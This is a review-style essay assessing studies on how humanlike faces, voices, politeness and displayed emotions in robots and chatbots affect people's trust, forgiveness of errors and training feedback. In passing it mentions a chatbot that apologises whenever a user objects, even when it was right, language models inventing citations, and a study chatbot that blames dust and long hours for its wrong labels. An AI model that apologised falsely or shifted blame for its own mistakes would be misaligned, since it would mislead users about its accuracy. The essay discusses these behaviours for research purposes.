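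SAM's intonation had a much larger effect. For one group, SAM's pitch rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong. Their d′ averaged 4.54, compared with 2.06 for a monotone voice and 2.16 for a voice that rose and fell at random. The random intonation made SAM seem more humanlike than the monotone but did not help people use its advice. The meaningful intonation was fair evidence because it tracked the errors perfectly. The researchers had also taught participants what it meant, so the large improvement is unsurprising. Carter and colleagues conclude that a humanlike feature improves people's use of advice only if it helps them predict when the system will fail.

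### Does the task matter?

A face may be more persuasive in some jobs than in others. Carter and colleagues list studies in which humanlike features did not change how people behaved with a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone looking for potholes and an industrial robot. In another study, people found an industrial robot's face distracting and reported trusting the robot less. But younger people, unlike older people, trusted and relied on a medical app more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor.

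Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust a system when its features suit the task. Recognising images seems like a job for a machine, so a face adds little. It might matter more when someone wants help judging another person's intentions. This explanation fits the pattern fairly well, but it came after the fact, and the medical app is a single example. A proper test would use the same two advisers for a technical task and a social one, and measure how much people relied on each adviser in each task.

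There is some evidence that a system's looks change which qualities people value in it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes an experiment in which warmth produced more trust than competence when a chatbot seemed humanlike, and less when it seemed machinelike. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game. They reported more trust in the robot when it was warm, and making it more humanlike did not change this effect. However, both versions used the same robot, so they differed little in humanlikeness. Both experiments measured trust in a short encounter, and in both the system's manner mattered at least as much as its looks.

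### When a face makes things worse

Adding a face can also reduce trust in a robot. Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed 74 people pictures of the Canbot U03, a robot with screens on its head and chest. Thirty-seven said they would trust it, 21 were unsure and 16 said they would not. After the researchers added a face, 20 of the 37 who had trusted the robot became unsure or stopped trusting it, while about half of the unsure group came to trust it. Overall, fewer people trusted the robot with a face, unless at least nine of the 16 who had distrusted it changed their minds.

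This is hard to interpret because the published account is ambiguous about which face people saw. The text points to a version with realistic human eyes, but a caption describes a smiling cartoon. Some of the switching may also be ordinary wavering, since nobody judged an unchanged robot twice. The reaction to the realistic eyes is clearer, since 80 percent of participants disliked them. All of this is stated trust in a picture. Participants came closest to relying on a robot when they were asked which of several was displaying the right answer to 997 × 1,066. Most of them, 64 percent, chose a robot with few visual changes whose answer was wrong, but they had nothing to lose by guessing.

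Researchers often explain such reactions with the uncanny valley, a hypothesis that the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. It holds that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost but not quite human, when liking drops sharply and people find the robot eerie. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. It could not establish whether the drop occurs, because too few of the studies used highly humanlike robots.

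The uncanny valley, if it is real, is about liking, and people may follow advice from something they find unpleasant. In the online drone experiment, people rated the humanlike robot as less calming than the machine with the text box (4.22 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), but they followed its advice at least as often.

The eeriness may come more from the idea that a machine has feelings than from its face. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes experiments by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in which people found a computer more unnerving when they were told it could feel hunger and fear, although it looked the same. On this account, the suggestion that a machine has experiences disturbs people because they regard experiences as exclusive to living things. However, a later analysis of many studies found that physical appearance often had a stronger effect.

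In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, 193 Korean students had a scripted counselling session with an AI called Cure, which appeared either as a photograph of a woman or as a faceless device. Cure presented upsetting material as plain fact, as something another person had told it, or as a painful experience of its own. The picture made no significant difference overall to trust, meaning confidence in Cure's ability as a counsellor, but the effect of Cure's disclosures depended on the picture. With the faceless device, trust tended to be highest when Cure passed on someone else's experience and lower when it claimed the pain as its own. With the photograph, people's evaluations generally rose as the disclosures became more personal.

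This suggests that people react badly when a system's words don't match its looks. If so, studies that vary only one of the two will often contradict each other. However, Jang and colleagues did not preregister their plan, and they removed 21 people from one of their six groups because the responses had arrived in a suspicious burst. The peak occurred in that same group, which had the faceless device and the borrowed experience. Overall, people also rated the faceless device as more humanlike and more authentic than the photograph, which raises doubts about the manipulation itself. Perhaps a stock photograph attached to a scripted chat mainly draws attention to the pretence.

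### Chatbots and culture

The largest experiment on humanlike chatbots found no overall effect on trust (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*). The study began with a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, who talked to GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food and then explained what had made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 percent), whether it understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Fewer than one in 200 brought up consciousness, although 75 percent called the chatbot at least somewhat conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire. If users rarely think about a chatbot's consciousness until asked, questionnaires may exaggerate how much they believe in it.

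Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then tested those features in an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, varying the chatbot's presentation and its sociability separately. The chatbot with the more humanlike presentation had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The more sociable chatbot was warmer, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Each change raised perceived humanlikeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and together they raised it by 0.39. Neither made the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent.

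Afterwards, participants played a trust game, in which a player decides how much to give a partner, hoping for a good return. They entrusted the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. With about 600 people in each of these groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for d is roughly −0.11 to 0.12, so any effect on this measure was very small.

The trust game measures behaviour, but playing it differs from relying on a chatbot's answers. Players decide whether to hand over points based on whether they expect fair treatment, while users decide whether to accept a medical fact or a piece of code based on whether they expect it to be correct. Carter and colleagues report a similar outcome in an earlier investment game, where players preferred robotic teammates with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them.

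Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that humanlike design left trust unchanged because it left perceived competence unchanged. The drone experiments are consistent with this explanation, since people who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. But this is a correlation, and the physical robot's small advantage in perceived intelligence did not noticeably increase reliance. Still, the explanation would account for why a face with no bearing on competence often has no effect.

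An average across countries can also hide effects that cancel out. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot. In Japan, they reported less trust in the version that had the name, the emoji and the informal style but not the sociable conversation. Culture may determine how people respond, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues infer from these results, but the analyses were exploratory. Comparing three humanlike versions with the plainest one in six countries gives 18 possible comparisons for every outcome, and about one of them would be significant by chance alone.

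Humanlikeness ratings also differed between countries before anyone varied the design. The same chatbot scored 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that gap could arise because people in some countries choose the top of a rating scale more readily. Behavioural measures such as the trust game are less affected by this.

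All of these chatbots used text with, at most, a still image. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a moving face in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*. Ten people with psychological training played distressed students and talked to an AI that was either a voice alone or a virtual human. They gave the voice 7.5 out of 10 for trust and the virtual human 7.05. Some liked having a friendly face to talk to, while others found it distracting, and one said that a voice alone let them imagine someone they trusted. The scores are weak evidence because the sample was tiny and the two versions may have differed in speech and timing as well as in having a face. The voice-only version ran on ChatGPT's voice mode, while the virtual human came from a different company.

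### After weeks of contact

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions, often with a kind of system the participants had never used. If a face matters mainly because it is new, or because people have nothing else to judge the system by, its effect should fade with use. Carter and colleagues cite a study that fits this expectation. Beginners reported more trust in robots that moved their heads like people, but only until they understood what the robots could do.

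*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest relevant trial, a six-month study of daily walking that recruited 280 students. For three of those months, some students had an AI partner called Alex, which chatted with them through an app and reported invented step counts of its own. Alex appeared either as a human in a hoodie with an "AI" logo or as a cyborg with robotic features. The students rated their bond with Alex after one, two and three months, and the ratings never differed significantly between the two versions. In interviews, many students said that Alex's looks had soon stopped mattering and that its style of conversation made it believable. A few said that the human version looked like them, but nobody said this about the cyborg.

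This is only weak evidence that appearance effects fade. Silacci and colleagues measured bond and step counts, not trust or reliance. They gave the first questionnaire after a month, so they could not measure any early difference, and the students may have misremembered their first impressions. The cyborg was also fairly humanlike. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 62 percent chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, even before many of the students dropped out.

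Long-term users of a virtual assistant report more trust in its integrity if they see it as humanlike, according to a study in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*. But the trust could just as well come first and lead people to see the assistant as humanlike.

People can come to check a system less as they gain experience with it, whatever it looks like. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an exciting trip out of phone range and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. By then people trusted it more and were checking much less. Their own experience influenced them far more than a demonstration of the robot's skill or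 reports from other users, which had little or only temporary effect. The study did not vary the robot's looks, and the cat was imaginary, but counting checks captures a supervisor's behavior better than trust ratings do. A comparable experiment with humanlike and plain versions of the same robot could show whether a face makes people stop checking sooner.

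## Are errors forgiven more readily when a system seems humanlike?

A humanlike face or manner could make people more or less forgiving of a system's mistakes. People make allowances for other people, so they may forgive a humanlike system more readily than a plain one. But humanlike features may also raise their expectations, making the same mistake more disappointing.

The second prediction rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot's work deserves 6 out of 10. It pleases a customer who expected 4 and disappoints one who expected 8, although both got the same service. Psychologists call this contrast. Expectations can also pull a judgment towards themselves, so that the customer who expected 8 sees what they hoped to see and rates the work above 6. This is assimilation. One formula can describe both:

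rating = P + a × (E − P)

Here P is the quality of the work, E is the quality the person expected, and a is how strongly, and in which direction, the expectation shifts the rating. If a is 0.25, the customer who expected 8 gives a rating of 6.5 (assimilation). If a is −0.25, the same customer gives 5.5 (contrast). Humanlike cues therefore deepen disappointment only if they raise expectations and people judge by contrast.

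Forgiveness is hard to measure because the result can depend on whether researchers look at how far trust falls or at how much remains. Suppose errors reduce trust in a humanlike adviser from 8 to 5, and trust in a plain one from 6 to 4. People would seem more forgiving of the plain adviser by the first measure, because it lost less trust, and of the humanlike one by the second, because they still trust it more.

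### When advice gets worse

The best-known evidence for forgiveness is *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. Greater uncertainty strengthened this effect.

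Expectations could explain this result too. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they see it work, and that a single error can permanently end that trust. People tend to be warier of other people at first, but once they trust someone, they often keep trusting them despite evidence that they shouldn't. If so, the plain computer may have lost more trust because people had expected more of it. Humanlike cues would then protect a system by lowering expectations of its accuracy, whereas the disappointment prediction assumes that they raise expectations.

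In a later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. Participants first guessed each word alone, then saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and made a final choice. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100 percent to 67.5, then 50, then zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

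The replication may have missed a real effect. Every participant dealt with all four agents, so people who had watched one agent go from perfect to useless might have expected the next to do the same. If the researchers divided the words evenly, participants also saw only six recommendations from each agent at each level of reliability. Trust resilience remains plausible, but these two papers don't establish it.

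### Clumsy robots

People sometimes like a robot more when it makes mistakes. In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), 45 people spent about 12 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot that asked them questions and then gave them Lego tasks. With 21 of them, the robot made eight mistakes, including repeating a question six times, cutting the participant off, and telling them to throw three blocks on the floor.

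People rated the faulty robot 4.30 out of 5 for likeability and the flawless one 3.93 (d of about 0.6, p = 0.044). They rated the two robots' intelligence almost the same. Mirnig and colleagues had predicted the gain in likeability from the pratfall effect, the psychological finding that a blunder can make an impressive person more attractive by making them seem more human. But people rated the faulty robot as slightly less humanlike (1.97 against 2.33), though this difference was not significant. The likeability result is also fragile, because it was the only one of three comparisons to reach significance, and did so narrowly.

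A simpler explanation is that the errors were funny and had no consequences for participants. Laughter was a typical reaction. The experiment also had no plain machine for comparison, so it can't show whether NAO's humanlike body made participants more forgiving.

People can like a faulty robot without thinking it competent. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. Participants rated the faulty robot as less competent and less reliable, but enjoyed the interaction more. People can also trust a robot less and still follow it. In emergencies simulated by Robinette and colleagues, people's attitude to a guide robot became significantly worse after its first error, but this did not affect their decision to follow it the next time. A supervisor who reacted this way would report being less confident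 in the system but would not check it any more carefully.

### When friendliness backfires

In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) found that politeness did little to improve how people rated robots that made errors. Thirty engineering students arranged coloured cubes that a robot arm brought them, and 29 others worked with a wheeled robot that visited three rooms to find the letters of a word. Each student used four versions of one robot, two polite and two strict, with one of each making errors. The polite versions greeted the students and let them choose the next cube or room, while the strict versions gave instructions and chose for them. The table shows the median trust ratings on a five-point scale.

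| Version | Robot arm | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 5 | 5 |
| Strict and correct | 5 | 4 |
| Strict and erring | 2.5 | 4 |
| Polite and erring | 1.25 | 4 |

People trusted the robot arm far more when it was strict and worked correctly than when it was polite and made errors. Kumar and colleagues report the same preference for both robots, but the wheeled robot's ratings don't support that. Its strict, working version and its polite, erring version had the same median trust and did not differ significantly on any measure. When the arm made errors, the polite version also had lower median trust than the strict one, but the difference was not significant.

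The wheeled robot's results offer slight evidence of disappointment. Errors significantly reduced trust in its polite version but had no detectable effect on trust in its strict version. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may raise expectations, which an error then violates. However, the two versions made different errors. The strict version brought cubes or visited rooms in an unhelpful order, while the polite version asked people to choose and then did something else, such as bringing a red cube when they had clicked on black. Ignoring a direct request is a worse failure, which could explain the pattern even if politeness had no effect.

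*Getting to Know Each Other* (2018) separates the effect of friendliness from that of the error more cleanly. NAO, a robot, tried to persuade people to agree with its rankings in two tasks. Between the tasks, some people had a social chat with the robot and others did a control task. When NAO had made conversational errors in the first task, the chat helped it recover and even increased its later influence. When the errors came after the chat, the chat backfired. The paper attributes this to contrast, because the chat had extended the robot's period of good performance before the errors. The study measured how far people moved toward the robot's rankings, which is closer to measuring reliance than a trust questionnaire is.

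The effect may vary by culture. *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-Building Dialogue in Social Agents* (Lucas, Boberg and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with American and Japanese participants, again found that a chat before the agent made errors backfired for the Americans. For the Japanese participants, the chat softened the effect of the errors, if it did anything. The interaction with culture was only marginally significant, so the difference between the two countries could be due to chance.

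### Angry customers

An evaluator's mood can also change how they respond to a humanlike system. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) first analyzed 461,689 customer sessions with a telecommunications company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same character, so the researchers counted how often people typed its name as a sign of how much they treated it as human. They measured anger by counting angry words. Angry customers who treated the chatbot as more human tended to be less satisfied.

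These data can't show which came first, because a customer might grow angry and start addressing the chatbot by name when the conversation is going badly. Crolic and colleagues controlled for how well the software recognised what customers typed, but that only roughly indicates whether it helped them. Customers rated 7.5 percent of the sessions, and those who bother to rate a chatbot may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

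The four experiments that followed are stronger evidence, because Crolic and colleagues could vary the chatbot's humanlikeness themselves. Angry customers who dealt with a humanlike chatbot rather than a plain one were less satisfied, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it. A humanlike chatbot that solved the problem did not harm the company's reputation. The researchers traced the negative effect to inflated expectations, and it faded when they led people to expect less of the humanlike chatbot.

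Crolic and colleagues report that customers who weren't angry slightly preferred the humanlike version. An average across all customers could therefore make a humanlike design look harmless while it made the angriest ones angrier. They argue that anger makes people more ready to blame and punish others, and a low rating is an easy way to punish.

### What people expected beforehand

Some experiments change expectations directly, by describing a system differently before people use it. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, led 24 people to expect either much or little from a robot pet, either Pleo (a dinosaur) or AIBO (a dog). Those who expected little were less disappointed. With 12 people per description, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

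*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test with 260 people. Participants planned a holiday with what they thought was an AI assistant, comparing trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. The researchers described the assistant using metaphors that differed in warmth and competence. "Toddler", for example, suggests high warmth and low competence, while "shrewd executive" suggests the opposite. The assistant was really a hidden person who did not know which description had been used.

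People rated the assistant as more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor suggested low competence. But when the metaphor led them to expect a warm assistant, they viewed it more positively and talked to it for longer. In the formula above, a was negative for competence and positive for warmth. This may be because competence is fairly easy to check in a travel task, while warmth is more a matter of interpretation.

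These results could have come from quirks of the few memorable metaphors tested, such as the humor of a toddler booking flights. Khadpe and colleagues partly addressed this in a second study with more metaphors, in which willingness to adopt the assistant fell quickly as the suggested competence rose. In a third study, people were more interested in trying a system if its description suggested high competence and warmth. A company therefore has a reason to oversell its assistant to new users, even if they later rate it worse because of the same description.

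A modest introduction could raise ratings just as artificially. If a is −0.25, lowering a customer's expectation from 8 to 4 raises the rating of the same work from 5.5 to 6.5. Someone comparing two assistants by their users' ratings would need to introduce both the same way.

### Does a humanlike look raise expectations?

That depends on which ability people are thinking of. For *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2021) collected pictures of 165 real robots and asked online participants what they would expect of each. The researchers sorted the robots by whether people mostly compared them to humans, animals or machines. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

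| Robot resembles | Competence | Ability to perceive and interpret |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| A machine | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| An animal | 0.50 | −0.14 |

Dennler and colleagues found that people shown pictures of robots expected the humanlike ones to see, hear and understand much more than the machinelike ones, and to be somewhat better at moving around and handling objects, but not to be more competent overall. A humanlike body might make it more disappointing when a robot mishears someone, but not when it makes an arithmetic mistake. The study measured first impressions and did not test how people reacted when a robot failed to meet their expectations.

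The results may conflict partly because the effect of humanlike cues depends on what people expect of the plain system. If people expect a computer to calculate perfectly, making it more humanlike could lower their expectations, as the resilience account requires. A name and a face could instead raise expectations, as Crolic and colleagues found, when people expect a plain customer-service chatbot to understand very little.

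Low expectations might also explain a result in *Who Is to Blame?*, where people played a game with one of several virtual agents. After the joint effort failed, they trusted a doglike agent most. The paper suggests that the dog performed better than people had expected. But participants who watched a short film introducing the agents before the game rated them all equally trustworthy, so the ratings don't directly show that they expected less of the dog. Rank could have a similar effect, since *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports the result stated in its title.

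Designers can also use humanlike wording to lower expectations. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) recommends that companies play down what their chatbots can do. Its example is Slack's chatbot, which told users, "I'm still just a bot. Sorry!" The apology is a humanlike cue, so the message can make the bot seem both more human and less capable.

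### Which errors people forgive

The harm an error causes, and who suffers it, seem to matter a great deal. NAO's mistakes interrupted a Lego game. In Ragni and colleagues' contest, a robot's mistake could even help its human opponent. Crolic's angry customers, by contrast, had a problem they needed to solve, and the chatbot's failure hindered them. These studies also differ in many other respects, and none varied both the severity of the error and the system's humanlikeness, so they don't show whether people respond less harshly to a serious mistake when the system seems humanlike.

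Kumar and colleagues found that errors damaged the robot arm's ratings far more than the wheeled robot's. One explanation they offer is that the arm's errors were more visible. It failed right in front of people, while those with the wheeled robot saw only the view from its camera. This fits the results better than their suggestion that people are more forgiving when they can easily correct an error, because people could fix the arm's misplaced cubes themselves.

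Repeated errors do not always make people dislike a system. NAO made eight in about 12 minutes, and people still liked it. The timing of errors may matter more than their number. In the persuasion experiment, errors reduced the robot's influence only when they came in the second task. According to Mirnig and colleagues, Gompei and Umemuro found that early speech errors might make a robot seem less sincere, while later ones might make it seem more familiar. The two findings are compatible if late errors make a robot seem more familiar but its advice less convincing.

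People can only forgive an error that they notice. Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, point out that a robot's looks can suggest abilities it doesn't have, which can disappoint people who notice the gap and lead those who don't to trust the robot too much. Many of the errors in these experiments were easy to notice, such as a repeated sentence or a cube of the wrong colour, so the results mainly concern disappointment.

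Language models often make less obvious errors. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll give the example of ChatGPT, which many users trusted before people discovered that it could invent citations. The experiments on humanlikeness and forgiveness described here used robots, simulated advisers, hidden operators and older customer-service software, so applying their results to current chatbots takes some guesswork. A friendly manner might make users lose goodwill toward a chatbot when they catch a false citation, but still help the chatbot if that manner made users less likely to check citations.

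### Apologies and trust repair

In experiments by de Visser and colleagues, an adviser's behavior after an error could matter more than whether it was a computer, an avatar or a human. When the advisers used humanlike ways of repairing trust, most of the differences between the three disappeared. A plain computer that does the same may therefore be able to gain much of the forgiveness that people give a humanlike one.

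Different ways of making up for a mistake have different effects. Mirnig and colleagues summarise an online survey by Lee and colleagues in which people judged a service robot that had made a mistake. An apology made the robot seem more competent and likeable, and either apologising or offering other options made people more willing to use it again. Compensation, such as a refund, made people more satisfied with the service but hesitant to reuse the robot. A related survey by Brooks and colleagues found that people judged a failed robot less harshly if it asked a human for help or tried another approach. How much this helped depended on the task, the severity of the failure and the risk.

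People don't always respond well when a robot apologizes for an error. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which people responded better when a robot politely acknowledged its mistake, and another in which they preferred a robot that ignored its errors to one that acknowledged or explained them. An apology may draw attention to an error that people would otherwise have overlooked.

Trying another approach can improve the result, while an apology changes only the presentation. An apology still deserves some credit if it shows that the system detected its own error and is less likely to repeat it. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user objects, even when its answer was right, provides no such evidence. If its users respond as people did in the survey by Lee and colleagues, they will still rate it as more competent.

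## How do a machine's body and displayed feelings change the feedback people give it?

Some machines learn directly from the people who judge them. A trainer presses a button to reward or punish a robot, demonstrates a movement for it to copy, or picks the next example for it to practise, and the robot adjusts its behaviour. Unlike a generous questionnaire rating, a generous reward affects what the system learns. If a machine's body or apparent feelings influence its trainer, they could therefore affect how the machine behaves after training ends.

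### Praise and punishment in a team game

Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008), in *The carrot and the stick*, tested this with a simple picture game. In their first experiment, 12 students played it with five partners in turn: a human, a computer and three robots. The robots were Tron-X, a fairly machinelike humanoid; PKD, an android with a realistic human face; and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The researchers told participants that they wouldn't meet their partners because the tournament was taking place in three cities at once. Participants saw only photographs of the robots.

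The participant and the partner each named or counted the objects in a picture, and both players' correct answers added to the team's score. The partner got 20 percent of its answers wrong in one set of 20 pictures and 40 percent wrong in another. The participant could give the partner plus points for right answers and minus points for wrong ones.

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people praised the very humanlike and animal-like robots more and punished them less, but the evidence is very weak. The overall tests found no significant difference among the five partners in praise or punishment (the lowest p-value was 0.090). The conclusion is based on comparisons between pairs of partners, with p-values from 0.020 to 0.054. Comparing all ten pairs on how often and how strongly people praised and punished, at both error rates, would take 80 tests. About four of these would fall below 0.05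 by chance, which is as many as the paper reports.

Even at face value, these comparisons show less punishment only for AIBO, not for PKD. The human partner also got much the same feedback as the computer, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to go easier on humanlike partners. Only one participant believed he had really played with a robot, and two were unsure, so any real differences might be reactions to the photographs of the robots. The human and the computer were presented without photographs.

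People did not punish a larger share of a partner's errors when the partner made more of them. Bartneck and colleagues contrast this with experiments on human teams, in which people punished poor contributors more. But the Bartneck study measured punishments as a share of errors, so a partner who made twice as many errors would still receive twice as many punishments if that share stayed the same.

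### A robot dog in the room

For the second experiment, Bartneck and colleagues kept only AIBO and the human partner, and recruited 25 students. Twelve sat back to back with their partner, close enough to hear AIBO's motors. For the other 13, the partner was in a different room, and AIBO appeared as a picture on the screen.

Participants praised AIBO more often than the human (p = 0.014), but they did not give it more points each time or punish it less, so the second experiment supports only half of the original claim. The praise result also just misses the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that corrects for testing four measures of feedback. *Well done, Robot!* (Reichenbach, Bartneck and Carpenter, 2006) had already reported the same result from the same 25 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

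The extra praise may have had nothing to do with AIBO's doglike body. The second experiment did not compare AIBO with a plain computer, and the researchers had told participants that the task would be much harder for a robot than for a person. Participants were also more satisfied with AIBO's performance than with the human's, although both had the same error rate. They may have been pleased that a robot could do the task at all, in which case a machine without a doglike body might have received just as much praise.

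The partner's presence in the room made no significant difference. But the experiment had only 12 people in one group and 13 in the other, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Participants also sat with their backs to AIBO and interacted with it through a computer, and only five believed they had really played with it. A robot that a trainer watches and touches could have a stronger effect.

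Participants seemed unaware that they were favouring AIBO. When they estimated how often they had praised each partner, they underestimated their praise for AIBO relative to the human (p = 0.036). If that finding holds up, developers could not rule out a bias by asking trainers about it and would need to compare logs of their feedback.

The game's rules also limit what the experiment can show about learning, because participants could praise only correct answers. In most real training, people can reward anything, so extra praise could also reward mistakes.

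### Feelings that fit the situation

A robot's displays of feeling, unlike its body, can change with its progress during a lesson. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching* (Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues, 2011), people demonstrated several dances to a robot that appeared to copy them. After each demonstration the robot received an accuracy score, and the participant chose whether to demonstrate the same dance again. The researchers had fixed the dancing and the scores in advance, and varied only the robot's spoken reactions to its scores. Some people heard appropriate emotions, some heard emotions that were often inappropriate, and others apathy.

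People who heard the robot express appropriate emotions demonstrated the dances significantly more often, and more accurately, than people in the other two groups. Since the robot's performance was the same for everyone, its reactions must have caused the difference. The emotions apparently had to be appropriate, because misplaced ones did not bring the same benefit. The appropriate reactions gave people no information about the robot's progress beyond the scores, so perhaps people made more effort because the robot seemed to care about the result. Because the robot was not really learning, the experiment can't show how much a learner would have gained from the better teaching.

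de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), in *Why Robots Should Be Social*, did use a robot that learned. It had an animated, childlike face projected onto a mask, and 38 people taught it to sort animals into categories such as mammals, fish and insects. In each of 50 rounds, the participant silently picked one of three animals on a touchscreen and tapped its category. The robot guessed which animal the participant had in mind, and the participant told it whether it was right.

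Both versions of the robot talked and showed joy or sadness after each guess. One version also looked at the animal least like those it already knew and said something like "I would like to learn this one." People teaching this version picked the animal it asked for 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. This robot guessed correctly in 63 percent of rounds, against 57 percent for the robot that made no requests (d = 0.72, p = 0.033). The difference is about three more correct guesses out of 50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from nearly zero to almost six.

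The requests clearly influenced what people taught, but it is less clear whether they improved learning, or how. The robot did not learn noticeably better from participants who followed its requests more often (r = 0.09). De Greeff and Belpaeme measured success during the lessons and did not give the two robots a common test afterwards. People who heard the requests chose more fish and insects and fewer mammals, so the two robots faced different questions, and one set may have been easier. A comparison robot that made random requests would have shown whether people taught better because they knew what the robot needed or because being asked made them more attentive.

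The benefit was significant among women, while men appeared less responsive to the requests. The difference between the sexes was also significant (p = 0.037), but it comes from groups of only eight to eleven people. Participants' personality scores did not explain the difference.

People also adapted their teaching when the robot made no requests. Mammals made up 40 percent of the animals in the collection, but only 33 percent of those people chose for the robot that made no requests and 27 percent of those they chose for the robot that did. Many participants said they had thought about what would be easy or hard for the robot to learn. A learner's expressions therefore influence a teacher who already has ideas about what the learner needs.

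### Studies with small or no effects

Later experiments with emotional robots have been less encouraging. In *Learning Word Groundings from Humans Facilitated by Robot Emotional Displays* (McNeill and Kennington, 2020), 21 people taught words to Cozmo, a small toylike robot on tracks. Each person taught it for 15 minutes while it displayed confusion or understanding and for 15 minutes while it did not. People gave more positive feedback with the displays than without them (16.3 instances per session, against 11.9) and slightly less negative feedback (6.6 against 7.4).

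McNeill and Kennington conclude that emotional displays improve the amount and quality of what people teach. But they did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and the amount of feedback varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 27.5 for positive feedback in the emotional sessions. Session order made a bigger difference. People averaged 9.8 instances of positive feedback in their first session and 16.8 in their second. Cozmo also guessed more words in the emotional sessions, which gave people more to approve of.

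The displays may not have been very informative either. The software that chose between confusion and understanding settled on just one of them in each session, so a robot could look confused or confident regardless of what it had learned.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, tied a robot's emotions closely to its learning. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. Many such systems do this by calculating a "temporal difference", the gap between how well things turned out and how well the system had predicted they would:

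temporal difference = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value predicted before)

Here γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The robot, again NAO, expressed joy when the difference was clearly positive and distress when it was clearly negative. It also expressed hope or fear when it anticipated such a difference.

Sixty-one people taught the robot NAO to turn its eyes red, green or blue on command. NAO showed no emotions to a third of them, showed emotions to another third, and both showed emotions and explained its hopes and fears to the rest. How people taught and how fast NAO learned did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers conclude that such emotions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. That conclusion is too strong, because with about 20 people per group the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

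Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens think the task was too easy. Anyone could see which colours NAO had learned, and the fear it showed about getting blue wrong gave people no reason to stop teaching it blue. The experiment also couldn't have detected lenient rewards, because the researchers had programmed in the correct reward for each colour and people's answers always matched it. People could influence the lesson only by choosing which colour to practise.

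The contrast with de Greeff and Belpaeme's robot suggests that a display helps when it gives teachers information they can act on. Leyzberg's dancing robot doesn't fit this explanation as well, because its reactions seem to have worked by motivating people. A learner's displayed feelings could plausibly both inform and motivate teachers, and an experiment would have to vary the information and the motivation separately to find out.

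### When a chatbot complains

A chatbot can describe its feelings at length, and people may comfort it when it makes mistakes. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 244 people labelled 20 images with a chatbot's help. The chatbot suggested correct labels for the first 12 and wrong ones for the last eight. It then apologised and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

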